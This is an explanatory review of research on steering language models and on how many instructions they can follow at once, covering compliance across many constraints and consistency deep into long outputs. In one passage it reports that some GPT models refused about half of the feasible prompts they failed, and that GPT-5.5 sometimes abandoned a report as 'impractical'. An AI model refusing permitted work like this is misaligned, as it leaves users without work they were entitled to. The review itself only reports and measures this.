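Chang and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the errors, mostly on the small Llama 3.1 8B. Rewording the prompt brought the amount of change closer to the target. When they dropped the demand to change nothing else and added concrete advice, such as combining short sentences, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. The demand may have made the model too cautious about making the requested changes. No wording reduced orthogonality much.

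Generating several drafts and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four drafts, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any model in the study managed with a single draft. So the small model could produce better rewrites, but it rarely did. Each further doubling of the number of drafts lowered the median error by only 0.031 at most. With this method, a person also has to read every draft unless a program can compute each one's distance from the target.

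Finally, they retrained the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They scored each output by its steering error, with lower errors giving higher scores. To keep the problem simple, they used only difficulty and formality and asked for a change in one at a time. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests based on texts the model had not seen in training.

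| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one draft | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Original, best of 128 drafts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Retrained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Retrained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Retrained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Retraining on the full error beat the best of 128 drafts. Almost all of the gain came from changing the requested property by the right amount, and orthogonality did not improve. The original model has an unfair advantage on orthogonality because it returned the source text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, and an unchanged text has no side effects. The two aims can conflict strongly. The model in the last row, which learned only to avoid side effects, had a miscalibration above 1. Leaving a text alone gives 1,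 so this model did worse on the requested property than if it had done nothing.

Chang and colleagues also report that retraining separated difficulty from formality. Before retraining, mean orthogonality was 0.216 for requests that moved both properties in the same direction and 0.330 for requests that moved them in opposite directions. Afterwards, the figures were 0.322 and 0.317. The gap closed mainly because results got worse for the easier requests, those that moved both properties in the same direction.

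The retrained model's rewrites can also look odd to a human reader. Told to make a news story less formal, it wrote that people were "all like super angry at this guy". Adverbs and interjections lower the formality score, so the rewrite succeeded by that measure. The filler also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, and the reading level rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6, although the instruction did not mention difficulty. An overseer who only gives instructions can't retrain the model and has to work with whatever tendencies the developer's training produced.

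### The pull of the default

An older benchmark measures steering relative to those habits. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, tested how far prompts could shift the apparent personality and opinions of six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. They gave a model one or more principles to follow, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work". They then asked it to answer yes or no to whether it would say other statements, some typical of a conscientious person and some of a careless one.

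The answers yield a distribution p that describes how strongly the model shows a trait without any steering, and a distribution pₖ for its behaviour after k principles. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the distributions of a model that always answers in the positive or the negative direction. W is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into another. The index for steering upwards is

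γ⁺ = [W(p, p⁺) − W(pₖ, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻)

It is 0 if the principles had no effect and negative if they backfired. The downward index has p⁻ in place of p⁺ in the numerator.

With a single principle, Llama 3 8B moved up by 0.22 of the full range and down by 0.56, averaged over the groups of traits. IBM's Granite 7B moved up by 0.05 and down by 0.16. Models were generally easier to push in the negative direction, such as towards being less agreeable. Adding principles usually increased the effect up to a plateau, which the more advanced models reached sooner. However, one of Microsoft's models sometimes moved less with more principles.

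The asymmetry could arise even if models don't resist. The index divides by the whole range, so a model that already gives the agreeable answer 80% of the time can move up by only about 0.2 but down by 0.8. Miehling and colleagues name both lack of room and resistance as causes, and the index doesn't separate them. Yes-or-no answers from small 2024 models are also weak evidence about how a current model writes.

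The idea that a model's defaults limit steering has held up better than the numbers. Drawing on earlier studies, *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) argues that training models to be helpful and harmless pulls them towards one educated, accommodating voice, which often persists when a user wants something else. *FATE-5* (2026) reports that prompts also tend to produce weaker personality traits than methods that change a model's weights or internal activity. In its experiments, however, stronger control over traits could make dialogue less natural.

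A manager who wants a plant manual has less to specify than a novelist who wants a rude, rambling narrator, because the manual is already close to the model's default voice.

### From a page to a manual

Newer models still miss simple targets on a single page. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash on writing passages of 300 or 600 words at one of five reading levels. Most levels spanned two school grades, and a program scored each passage by averaging four readability formulas. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash hit the requested level 31.6% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 21.1%. The models did much better on length, with passages within about 12% of the requested word count on average, though the software helped by asking for extra words at the easier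 levels and generating again when the length was off.

All three models missed the requested reading levels in the same pattern. Their passages were about two or three grades too easy at the two easiest levels, around six grades too hard at the middle level, and 9 to 12 grades too hard at the top two. The models exaggerated the request in both directions, much as the small models tested by Cheng and colleagues overshot on formality.

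This is a steerability gap more than a producibility gap, because the models could write at the requested level but seldom did so from a single prompt. When a program scored existing passages and had the models make small edits until the score matched the target, GPT-5 mini succeeded in 92.5% of runs and Grok 4.1 Fast in 98.8%. All three are low-cost models whose makers have since released newer generations. With only 38 passages per model, the exact percentages are uncertain, but a six-grade gap on an ordinary request is too large for the small sample to explain.

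A 600-word passage is as long as one section of the plant manual, so some of these results carry over directly. A consistent error doesn't average out over a longer text. If every section comes out six grades too hard, so does the manual. Random errors do cancel in the manual's average, but a new operator who opens it at section 40 may still find that section too hard or too easy. At a hit rate of 30%, about 30 of the 100 sections would be at the right level. The consistent error is easier to fix, because the manager can aim lower in one standing instruction and expect every section to shift.

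*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, 2026) finds that control often gets worse as requests move from what a text should express, to how it should express it, to the concrete form that should take. A long artifact has far more concrete detail than a headline or a single page. A target like the one in the headline test hardly makes sense for a 60,000-word text, since nobody could hold all those words in mind and steer towards them.

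The short tests also don't measure how the earlier parts of a long text affect the later ones. Chang and colleagues used one request and one reply, and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* tested single prompts with one concept at a time. If the first section of a manual comes out too formal, the model has a formal example to follow when it writes the rest. Once the manager has corrected that section, it could show the model the wanted style better than any adjective in the brief.

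## How many instructions can a model follow at once?

Most of the steerability tests required only a few properties at a time, but the plant manager's brief contains 20 instructions. A model can be good at following each one and still rarely follow all 20 in the same section.

Researchers often study this with instructions that a program can check. IFEval, which Jeffrey Zhou, Tianjian Lu and colleagues published in 2023, made the approach standard. It has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning "AI" at least three times. A program gives the same result every time and doesn't overstate compliance, as models tend to when they act as judges. It can check the manager's 700-word limit and the ban on supplier names, but not whether a new operator would understand the section.

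Current models do well on IFEval. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranks first on the leaderboard site LLM Stats, with 95.0%. But an IFEval prompt contains only one to three instructions, so the manager can't use that score to predict how well a model will follow 20 at once.

### The product rule

Compliance with several constraints has two measures. Suppose a model writes m outputs under n constraints each, and let sᵢⱼ be 1 if output i meets constraint j and 0 if it doesn't. Then

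per-constraint compliance = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

joint compliance = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

The first measure is the share of individual constraints that the model meets. The second is the share of outputs that meet every constraint, because missing one constraint makes the output's product 0.

Suppose the model meets each of the manager's 20 instructions in 95% of sections. If the failures are independent, the chance that a section meets all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For 90% of sections to meet all 20, the model would have to meet each instruction in 99.5% of sections.

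If failures aren't independent, manuals with the same 95% rate can differ greatly. All the failures could fall in the same five sections, leaving the other 95 perfect. They could also be spread evenly, so that every section breaks exactly one instruction and none is perfect.

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 216 writing tasks. They gave each task between one and ten compatible instructions, varying only the number. As instructions were added, the share of individual instructions followed fell slowly, while the share of responses that followed all of them fell steeply. The decline was regular enough that a simple regression on the results for up to nine instructions predicted the share of responses following all ten to within about 3 percentage points. In a similar test with up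 to six coding style rules, the share of programs that worked stayed roughly level, while the share that followed every style rule fell.

### Up to twelve constraints in a short text

A larger test is Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which Vasileva (2026) describes in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. Models wrote short texts that had to meet 1 to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types. These ranged from ordinary requirements, such as including certain words or writing exactly three paragraphs, to puzzle-like ones, such as starting each sentence with the last word of the previous one. Vasileva discarded combinations that no text could satisfy, ran 15 models on about 4,500 prompts, and used programs to do all the scoring.

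With k constraints, average per-constraint compliance closely followed

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

so each added constraint lowered the rate to 92.2% of what it had been. Vasileva fitted the curve on one to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for 9 to 12 with an average error of 0.2 points. At eight constraints, models met 41% of individual constraints but all eight together only 5.7% of the time. The table gives per-constraint compliance for six of the models and, in the last column, the number of constraints at which joint compliance first fell below half.

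| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Joint compliance below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 16.9% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 1 |

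For 12 of the 15 models, joint compliance was below half by three constraints.

As more constraints were added, the models kept following some much better than others. Structural constraints, such as exact counts of sentences or paragraphs, lost about twice as much of their initial success rate per added constraint as lexical ones, which concern particular words and letters. When given a single constraint, the models met an exact sentence count 100% of the time and avoided a given word 98% of the time. Averaged over all the tests, those rates fell to 54% and 90%. Vasileva attributes the difference to the need to keep track of a count throughout the text, whereas a required word only has to appear once. Models should therefore follow the plant manager's ban on supplier names more reliably than the rule that each warning comes before its step.

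### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva argues that failures on different constraints are nearly independent, so the chance of following all of them would be roughly the product of the rates for following each one. The evidence is a score for how often two constraints fail in the same output, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. The average pair scored 0.067. The few high scores came from constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a model that writes the wrong number of sentences fails the sentence count and also any acrostic that the sentences' first letters should spell.

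Models satisfy all their constraints at once far more often than they would if success on each constraint were independent. At eight constraints, the average success rate per constraint was 40.7%, so the joint rate under independence would be 0.407⁸, or 0.08%. The observed joint rate was 5.7%, about 75 times as high.

Part of the discrepancy comes from averaging over models with unequal success rates. If one model meets each constraint 80% of the time and another never meets any, their average rate is 40%, which would give 0.07% for eight constraints. But the first model meets all eight 17% of the time, so the pair's average is over 8%. Multiplying the rates within each of Vasileva's 15 models before averaging gives about 1.5%, and three-quarters of that comes from GPT-5.5.

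If constraints are drawn purely at random, differences in their difficulty have little effect on average joint compliance, because two effects roughly cancel. Some prompts get mostly easy constraints, which raises the average. Others mix easy and hard constraints, which lowers it, because one hard constraint can make the model fail an otherwise easy set. Easy constraints raise the average overall only if they tend to appear in the same prompts. Discarding impossible combinations may have caused some of this clustering, because it removed about 82% of random sets of eight.

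The rest of the gap probably comes from failures that occur together. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible prompts that they failed, and a refusal breaks many constraints at once. Suppose a model refuses half of all prompts, meeting no constraints on those, and independently meets each constraint 90% of the time on the rest. Overall, it meets each constraint 45% of the time. If all its failures were independent, it would meet all eight constraints in a prompt 0.17% of the time, but it actually does so 21.5% of the time.

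Even weak correlations between constraints add up, because eight constraints form 28 pairs. If a model meets each of the eight half the time, and the outcomes are independent, it meets all eight 0.4% of the time. A correlation of 0.067 between every pair raises that to about 1.5% under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated yes-or-no outcomes.

Vasileva reports that models do better than the product rule predicts, by 26 points with one constraint and by 1 point with 12. With one constraint there is nothing to multiply, so the 26-point excess can only come from the baseline, which probably used success rates averaged over all constraint counts.

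The product rule therefore correctly predicts that joint compliance falls steeply, but it underestimates compliance when failures cluster. For the plant manager, clustering would mean fewer faulty sections, each with more faults.

### Planning, second passes and retries

Vasileva tried three remedies on each of three models. Telling a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse. Allowing a longer response, without any planning, helped DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose joint compliance then fell below half at five constraints instead of three.

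Asking models to check and revise their own text raised joint compliance (meeting every constraint at once) by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude Opus 4.7. Models could handle one or two more constraints when they generated five texts and at least one had to meet every constraint.

Five attempts helped less than they would have if the attempts were independent. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 30%, five attempts would reach 83%, a gain of 53 points. The largest gains Vasileva observed were 22 to 24 points, where independent attempts would have gained 51 to 54. The five texts were nearly always different, but when one failed on a prompt, the others tended to fail too. A manager who rejects a section and says only "try again" may well get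 a new text with the same fault.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Constraint Saturation Evaluation probably understates how often models would succeed in ordinary writing. Many of its constraints are odd, and the average model failed more than a quarter of the time when given only one. When a prompt set a word count, the target was between 40 and 60 words, which leaves little room to satisfy 12 constraints. A 600-word section has more room for required words, but it also gives the model more chances to break a ban.

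Scoring problems also distort the comparison between models. Models were supposed to put their answer between two tags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 47% of responses. When the tags were missing, the program scored the whole response, including any reasoning the model had written. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, while the other models kept the lower limit. Some checks were also too easy to pass. When a prompt required code blocks, 82% of the passing responses contained empty ones.

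None of this explains away the steep decline, which appeared in all 15 models. Harada and colleagues had already found it in more ordinary tasks. But seven constraints is not a general limit, even for GPT-5.5.

### Hundreds of rules

Models can handle far more instructions when each one is a word to include. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. With 500 words on the list, even the best models included only 68% of them.

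*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a study that also reviews earlier work, recounts three patterns of decline. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a threshold and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined linearly. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, with the largest losses at the start.

This limit has since risen a lot. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a May 2026 rerun in which newer models included every word on a 500-word list. The company, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, had to extend the list to thousands of words to find where they failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at about 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half of 5,000. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip. At 5,000 words, 99% still leaves out 50, so joint compliance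 (following every instruction at once) can still be zero.

Joint compliance for the same model, GPT-5.5, fell below half at seven of Vasileva's mixed constraints. How many instructions a model can follow depends heavily on what they require and on whether missing one counts as failure.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested a mix of rules closer to a style guide. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules were always present: a word range, a paragraph count, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule.

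| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Having more rules to break explains only part of this decline. Each rule was also followed less reliably as the number of rules grew, even though the added rules were simple ones about single words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all ten rules 93.8% of the time, which implies 99.4% for each rule if they are independent. At that rate it would follow all 40 rules 77% of the time, but it did so only 23.8% of the time, which implies 96.5% per rule.

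Eliav also varied the format and placement of the rules. No format was reliably best among markdown (plain text with simple formatting symbols), plain text, prose and tables. Most differences were small, but with 40 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash did far worse with prose than with plain text. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt (the text a service's operator supplies) to the user's message raised per-constraint compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. A manager would have to test format and placement on the model in use.

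### Instructions from real applications

Instructions in real applications are longer and messier than any of these lists. In *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected 707 instructions based on 50 real applications in which models act as agents. The instructions averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. Programs checked some of the constraints and GPT-4o judged others. OpenAI's o1-mini met the largest share of individual constraints, 59.8%. Alibaba's QwQ-32B had the highest share of instructions with every constraint met, 27.2%. GPT-4o, which had scored 87.0% on IFEval, met 58.5% of these constraints.

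If o1-mini met each of 11.9 constraints independently at its average rate, it would follow about 0.2% of the instructions in full, but it followed 26.9%. One reason is that 11.9 is an average, and instructions with only a few constraints are much easier to follow in full. Qi and colleagues also left out conditional constraints whose condition never arose. When the condition did arise, the models did badly. For example, o1-mini met 37.5% of conditional constraints, compared with 80.8% of those conveyed by examples. A plant manual is full of conditional rules, such as adding a warning whenever a step involves pressure.

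Real instructions can also contradict each other. Vasileva and Harada's group removed clashing combinations beforehand, but nobody does that for the manager. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found that compliance fell as the number of instructions rose to ten, and that growing tension between the instructions was an important reason. This is consistent with Vasileva's finding that compatible constraints rarely interfere, but it makes that finding less useful for an ordinary brief.

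Vasileva separately tested prompts that no text could satisfy, such as one that banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone". Models tended to include the required word and break the ban. If the brief bans supplier names but requires the full name of every part, and some of those names include the supplier's, the model will probably break the ban.

### What goes missing, and where

When a model must include hundreds of specific words in a report, its usual error is to leave some out, and the report reads normally without them. Some newer models fail more visibly when the number of required words is extreme. In Arize's rerun, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway through the report and wrote that the request was impractical, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote almost no report.

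Which instructions a model misses depends partly on their order. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models favoured earlier instructions. According to Kutomanov's review, this bias was slight for short lists, peaked at 150 to 200 instructions and faded at higher numbers, where errors were spread evenly. Purpura, Wang and colleagues tested five models with up to 20 constraints typical of business writing in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), and found that some favoured the beginning of the list and others the end. In Vasileva's test, with at most 12 constraints in shuffled order, position explained less than 0.5% of the variation in success.

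There is no order that can safely be recommended for a brief of 20 instructions, but repeating the instructions looks more promising. Kutomanov's review describes experiments from 2026 in which repeating them at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

### Which limits have moved

The number of simple required words that models could include grew about tenfold in the year before Arize's rerun. Progress on mixed constraints is smaller but substantial. In Vasileva's test, the rate of meeting all constraints at once fell below half at two constraints for GPT-5.2, three for GPT-5.4 Pro and seven for GPT-5.5. None of these tests includes the GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 models, whose limits are probably higher.

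Further gains in reliability could matter a great deal for a brief with as many rules as the manager's. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all 20 rules 75% of the time, which corresponds to 98.6% compliance per rule if compliance with each rule is independent. Raising the per-rule rate to 99.5% would raise the rate of following all 20 to 90%, although about ten of the manual's 100 sections would still break at least one instruction.

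## Do instructions still hold deep into a long output?

A model that follows all 20 instructions in one section of the plant manual may still break one later, because even a small failure rate adds up over 100 sections. If the model follows an instruction in 99% of sections, and the failures are independent, it has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of following it in all 100. To have a 90% chance, it would need to follow the instruction in 99.9% of sections. Even if it followed each of the 20 instructions at that rate, it would follow all 20 throughout in only 14% of manuals.

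These figures assume that the model is as reliable in section 90 as in section 2, which may be too generous.

### A brief inside a growing text

When the model starts the manual, the 800-token brief is nearly all the text in its context window. The brief stays there as the model writes, but each section adds about 800 tokens, so the brief's share of the text falls to half after one section and to 1% by the start of section 100.

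The model draws on earlier text through its attention layers. For each new token, an attention layer gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. If sⱼ is a score for how relevant token j is to the next step, its weight is

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

Every token the model writes adds a term to the sum, which leaves less weight for the brief. Suppose a token in the brief always gets 20 times the weight of a token in the manual. The brief as a whole then gets 95% of the weight at the start of section 2, but only 17% at the start of section 100. Training can counteract this by teaching the model to score an instruction much higher when it applies. Dilution therefore makes distant instructions harder to follow, but not impossible.

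The finished sections influence the next one too. If the first 50 sections all end with a checklist, section 51 probably will as well, even if the model gives the brief little weight. The same tendency can spread a mistake. Suppose each section has a 1% chance of breaking a rule if no earlier section has broken it, and every later section copies the breach. As before, 37% of manuals have no faulty sections, but the average number of faulty sections per manual rises from 1 to 37.

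To stay coherent, the model also has to find facts that are only in its own earlier text. For example, it has to get the order of the valves from section 12 to give the same order in section 71.

### Requirements for particular places

*LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models carry out an instruction at the right place in a long text. It asked for outputs of about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, such as a diary with an entry for every week or a design for a 100-floor skyscraper. Each prompt included five instructions that applied at a single point (e.g. a gym on floor 34), one that applied to a range (e.g. shops on floors 1 to 9) and one that recurred (e.g. a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th).

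The models date from 2024 or earlier, and they did badly. At 16,000 tokens, the best of them, GPT-4o mini, wrote 97% of the required parts but carried out only 33% of the placed instructions. GPT-4o wrote 67% of the parts, often giving a few examples instead of the whole text. Accuracy began to fall noticeably after about 4,000 tokens, or five sections of the plant manual.

Scores fell on the longer task mainly because models left more of the text unwritten. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B carried out 27.1% of all placed instructions at 16,000 tokens and 21.7% at 32,000. In the parts it actually wrote, the share rose from 29.7% to 34.4%, as it did for every other model tested at both lengths. This rise doesn't show that instructions hold better in longer texts, because a model that stops early writes mostly the opening parts, where compliance is highest. The longer versions were also different tasks,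 such as a daily diary instead of a weekly one.

Some of the decline could come from the content, since a diary gets harder to continue as its events pile up. Kutomanov removed that complication by having GPT-4o mini replace certain words with others in a meaningless text. The share of correct replacements still fell as the text got longer.

### Up to 500 sections

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VOLTBench, which tests longer outputs and also runs each prompt five times. Models had to write stories, diaries, code libraries and other texts with 5 to 500 sections. The main measure of volatility is the length variation coefficient, the standard deviation of the five lengths divided by their mean. The table shows results for a story of 100 sections and 20,000 words.

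| Model | Mean length in words | Mean number of sections | Length variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.0 | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 20.7 | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 4.3 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 7.0 | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 350 | 4.3 | 26.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 2.0 | 1.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably stopped after two sections, so low variation isn't necessarily good. LongWriter-8B, a version of Llama retrained to write at length, came closest to the target but varied the most. Across the benchmark, models failed about half of the requests for up to 50 sections and every request for more than 50.

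In another test, some sections had to begin with a word starting with a given letter, contain a given keyword and follow a given theme. When 100 of 500 sections carried such constraints, no model met them in more than 40 of those sections. That figure combines failing to follow constraints with stopping early. A model that stops after 45 sections misses every constraint in the other 455, however well it follows the ones it reaches.

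Hard limits stopped some of these models, which date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o mini could produce at most about 16,000 tokens in one response, while 500 sections of 200 words need about 133,000. But an output of 959 words is far below that limit, so training must explain much of the shortfall. He and colleagues confirmed this with Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote 445 words and 10 of the 100 sections even at temperature zero. They then blocked the token that ends a text until the last section, and raised the probability of the next heading whenever a section was long enough. With these changes the same model wrote 15,651 words and 88 sections, so it could produce a long text but normally ended it early.

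Output limits are now much higher. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of AI coding, lists a maximum of 128,000 tokens per response for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models. The 80,000-token manual fits within that limit if the model's reasoning, which also counts towards it, uses no more than 48,000 tokens.

### What attention shows about the failures

He and colleagues also measured attention in two small Qwen2.5 models as they wrote a diary of 40 entries. At each step, they averaged the attention weight on the words in the prompt that stated the requirements. While a model was writing the entries in order, this average peaked at the start of each one.

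The failures coincided with breaks in this rhythm. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the peaks stopped after about 1,500 tokens, the weight dropped almost to zero, and the text became repetitive. In the 7-billion-parameter model, an unusually high peak appeared around token 750, just before the model skipped from an early section to the last. In a similar case, a model wrote chapters 1 to 10 and then chapter 40.

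He and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. Some decline is inevitable because the weights add up to one and the text keeps growing, but that can't explain a sudden collapse. The failure could also cause the decline, since a model that has started to repeat itself can continue from its last few words alone and so may give the brief little weight. He and colleagues attribute some early endings to the prompt dropping out of the context window, but this seems unlikely for outputs of about a thousand words, since Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, has a window of 128,000 tokens.

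### Hitting a requested length

Length is a useful test of control because anyone can check it. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that most models could not satisfy requests for more than 2,000 words. A year later, the benchmark LIFEBench tested a wide range of target lengths and showed that models still struggled to hit them precisely.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, argue that models lack an internal sense of how long their text is. Models work in tokens, not words, and ordinary training gives them little reason to keep count. LARFT, their training method, rewards a text of L words written for a target of c words with

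R = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

A 900-word section written for a 700-word target would get a reward of 0.71. LARFT also has the model count the words in its own finished texts and trains it on the right answers. Scores for four small open models rose by an average of 20.9 points across three length benchmarks. Most of the gain probably came from the reward, since LARFT beat the best reward-only method by only 4.6 points. All the targets were below 4,000 words.

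Current models vary widely in how closely they follow a requested length. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, asked for 10,000-word stories in a single response. GPT-5.6 Luna came within 20% of the target on the first attempt 74% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 21% of the time. That is far better than the VOLTBench results at 20,000 words, but a 60,000-word manual with a 20% margin could still run from 48,000 to 72,000 words.

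An upper limit on length is easier to respect than an exact target, but many new models still exceed it. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) had 20 models write military planning documents from a packet of source files and told them not to exceed 3,000 words. Seven models never exceeded the limit, and eleven exceeded it more than half the time.

| Model | Mean length in words | Documents over 3,000 words |
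|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,090 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 39 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 30 of 30 |

A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's documents, which lowers its average. The instruction had a strong effect on GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 7,084 words without a limit. Keeping to the limit seems to be a separate skill from writing good content, since Claude Opus 5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra for content. More reasoning didn't help Gemini 3.8 Flash keep to the limit, as its average rose from 4,922 words at low effort to 5,453 at high effort.

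Asking for fewer words would not reliably correct this, because Claude Opus 5's documents ranged from 2,846 to 7,069 words.

### Contradictions in long stories

Most research on coherence in long outputs has used fiction. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They then used a checker based on OpenAI's o4-mini to look for 19 kinds of contradiction, such as a character whose name changes or a journey given two different durations. The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to story length.

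The proportion matters because the number of pairs of passages that could contradict each other grows with the square of the length. If every pair had the same chance of doing so, a story ten times as long would have a hundred times as many contradictions, or ten times as many per page.

Wan and Chen extended this benchmark to 100,000 words. Judges miss more contradictions in very long texts. When the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read whole stories, the number of contradictions it reported per 10,000 words dropped by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again between 50,000 and 100,000, although the writing hadn't improved. Wan and Chen therefore had it report only contradictions that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words, including conflicts with anything earlier. The table gives the number of contradictions per 10,000 words for stories the model wrote chapter by chapter from an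 outline, with a running summary of earlier chapters.

| Length of story in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 9.4 |

As the stories became ten times as long, the contradiction rate rose by 29% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 41% for GPT-5.6 Luna, with most of the increase before 20,000 words. If any two parts of a story had been equally likely to contradict each other, the rate would have risen by 900%. When the models used a structured record of characters, events and unresolved plot points instead of a summary, both had about 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words at the full length. *ConWriter* (2026) also found that explicit tracking reduces contradictions compared with writing a story directly.

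Even a steady error rate produces many errors in a long text. At GPT-5.6 Luna's rate with a running summary, a 60,000-word text would contain about 50 contradictions. A manual has fewer invented details than a novel, but a contradiction about a valve matters more than one about a character's eye colour.

Absolute contradiction rates depend heavily on the judge. Li and colleagues reported 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words for GPT-5 with reasoning. Counting the same way, Wan and Chen found 5.4 for 10,000-word stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in one response. A newer model from the same company is unlikely to contradict itself about 50 times as often, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the judges. Li and colleagues also planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. Their checker found 55% of them, and two professional novelists found 17%.

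In the stories that Li and colleagues examined, six of seven common types of contradiction appeared on average 34% to 49% of the way through, rather than near the end. The facts they contradicted came 20% to 24% of the way through. Two points chosen at random would fall later, at one third and two thirds of the way through on average. Stories probably establish most of their facts early, which leaves plenty to contradict by the middle, though the checker may also miss more of the late errors.

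Contradictions also tended to occur where the model was less certain. In two Qwen3 models, the entropy of the next-token probabilities was 12% and 19% higher in contradictory passages than in the text as a whole. A model writing the plant manual is uncertain in the same way when it chooses between the inlet and outlet valves.

### Finding and tracking information at a distance

Tests of how well models read long inputs help explain these failures, since a model has to read its own manual as it writes. In the simplest tests, the model has to find a sentence hidden in a long text. According to Kutomanov's review, nearly all of the 17 models tested on RULER, a 2024 benchmark, could do this. But when they had to find several hidden sentences or combine facts, only half still performed satisfactorily at 32,000 tokens.

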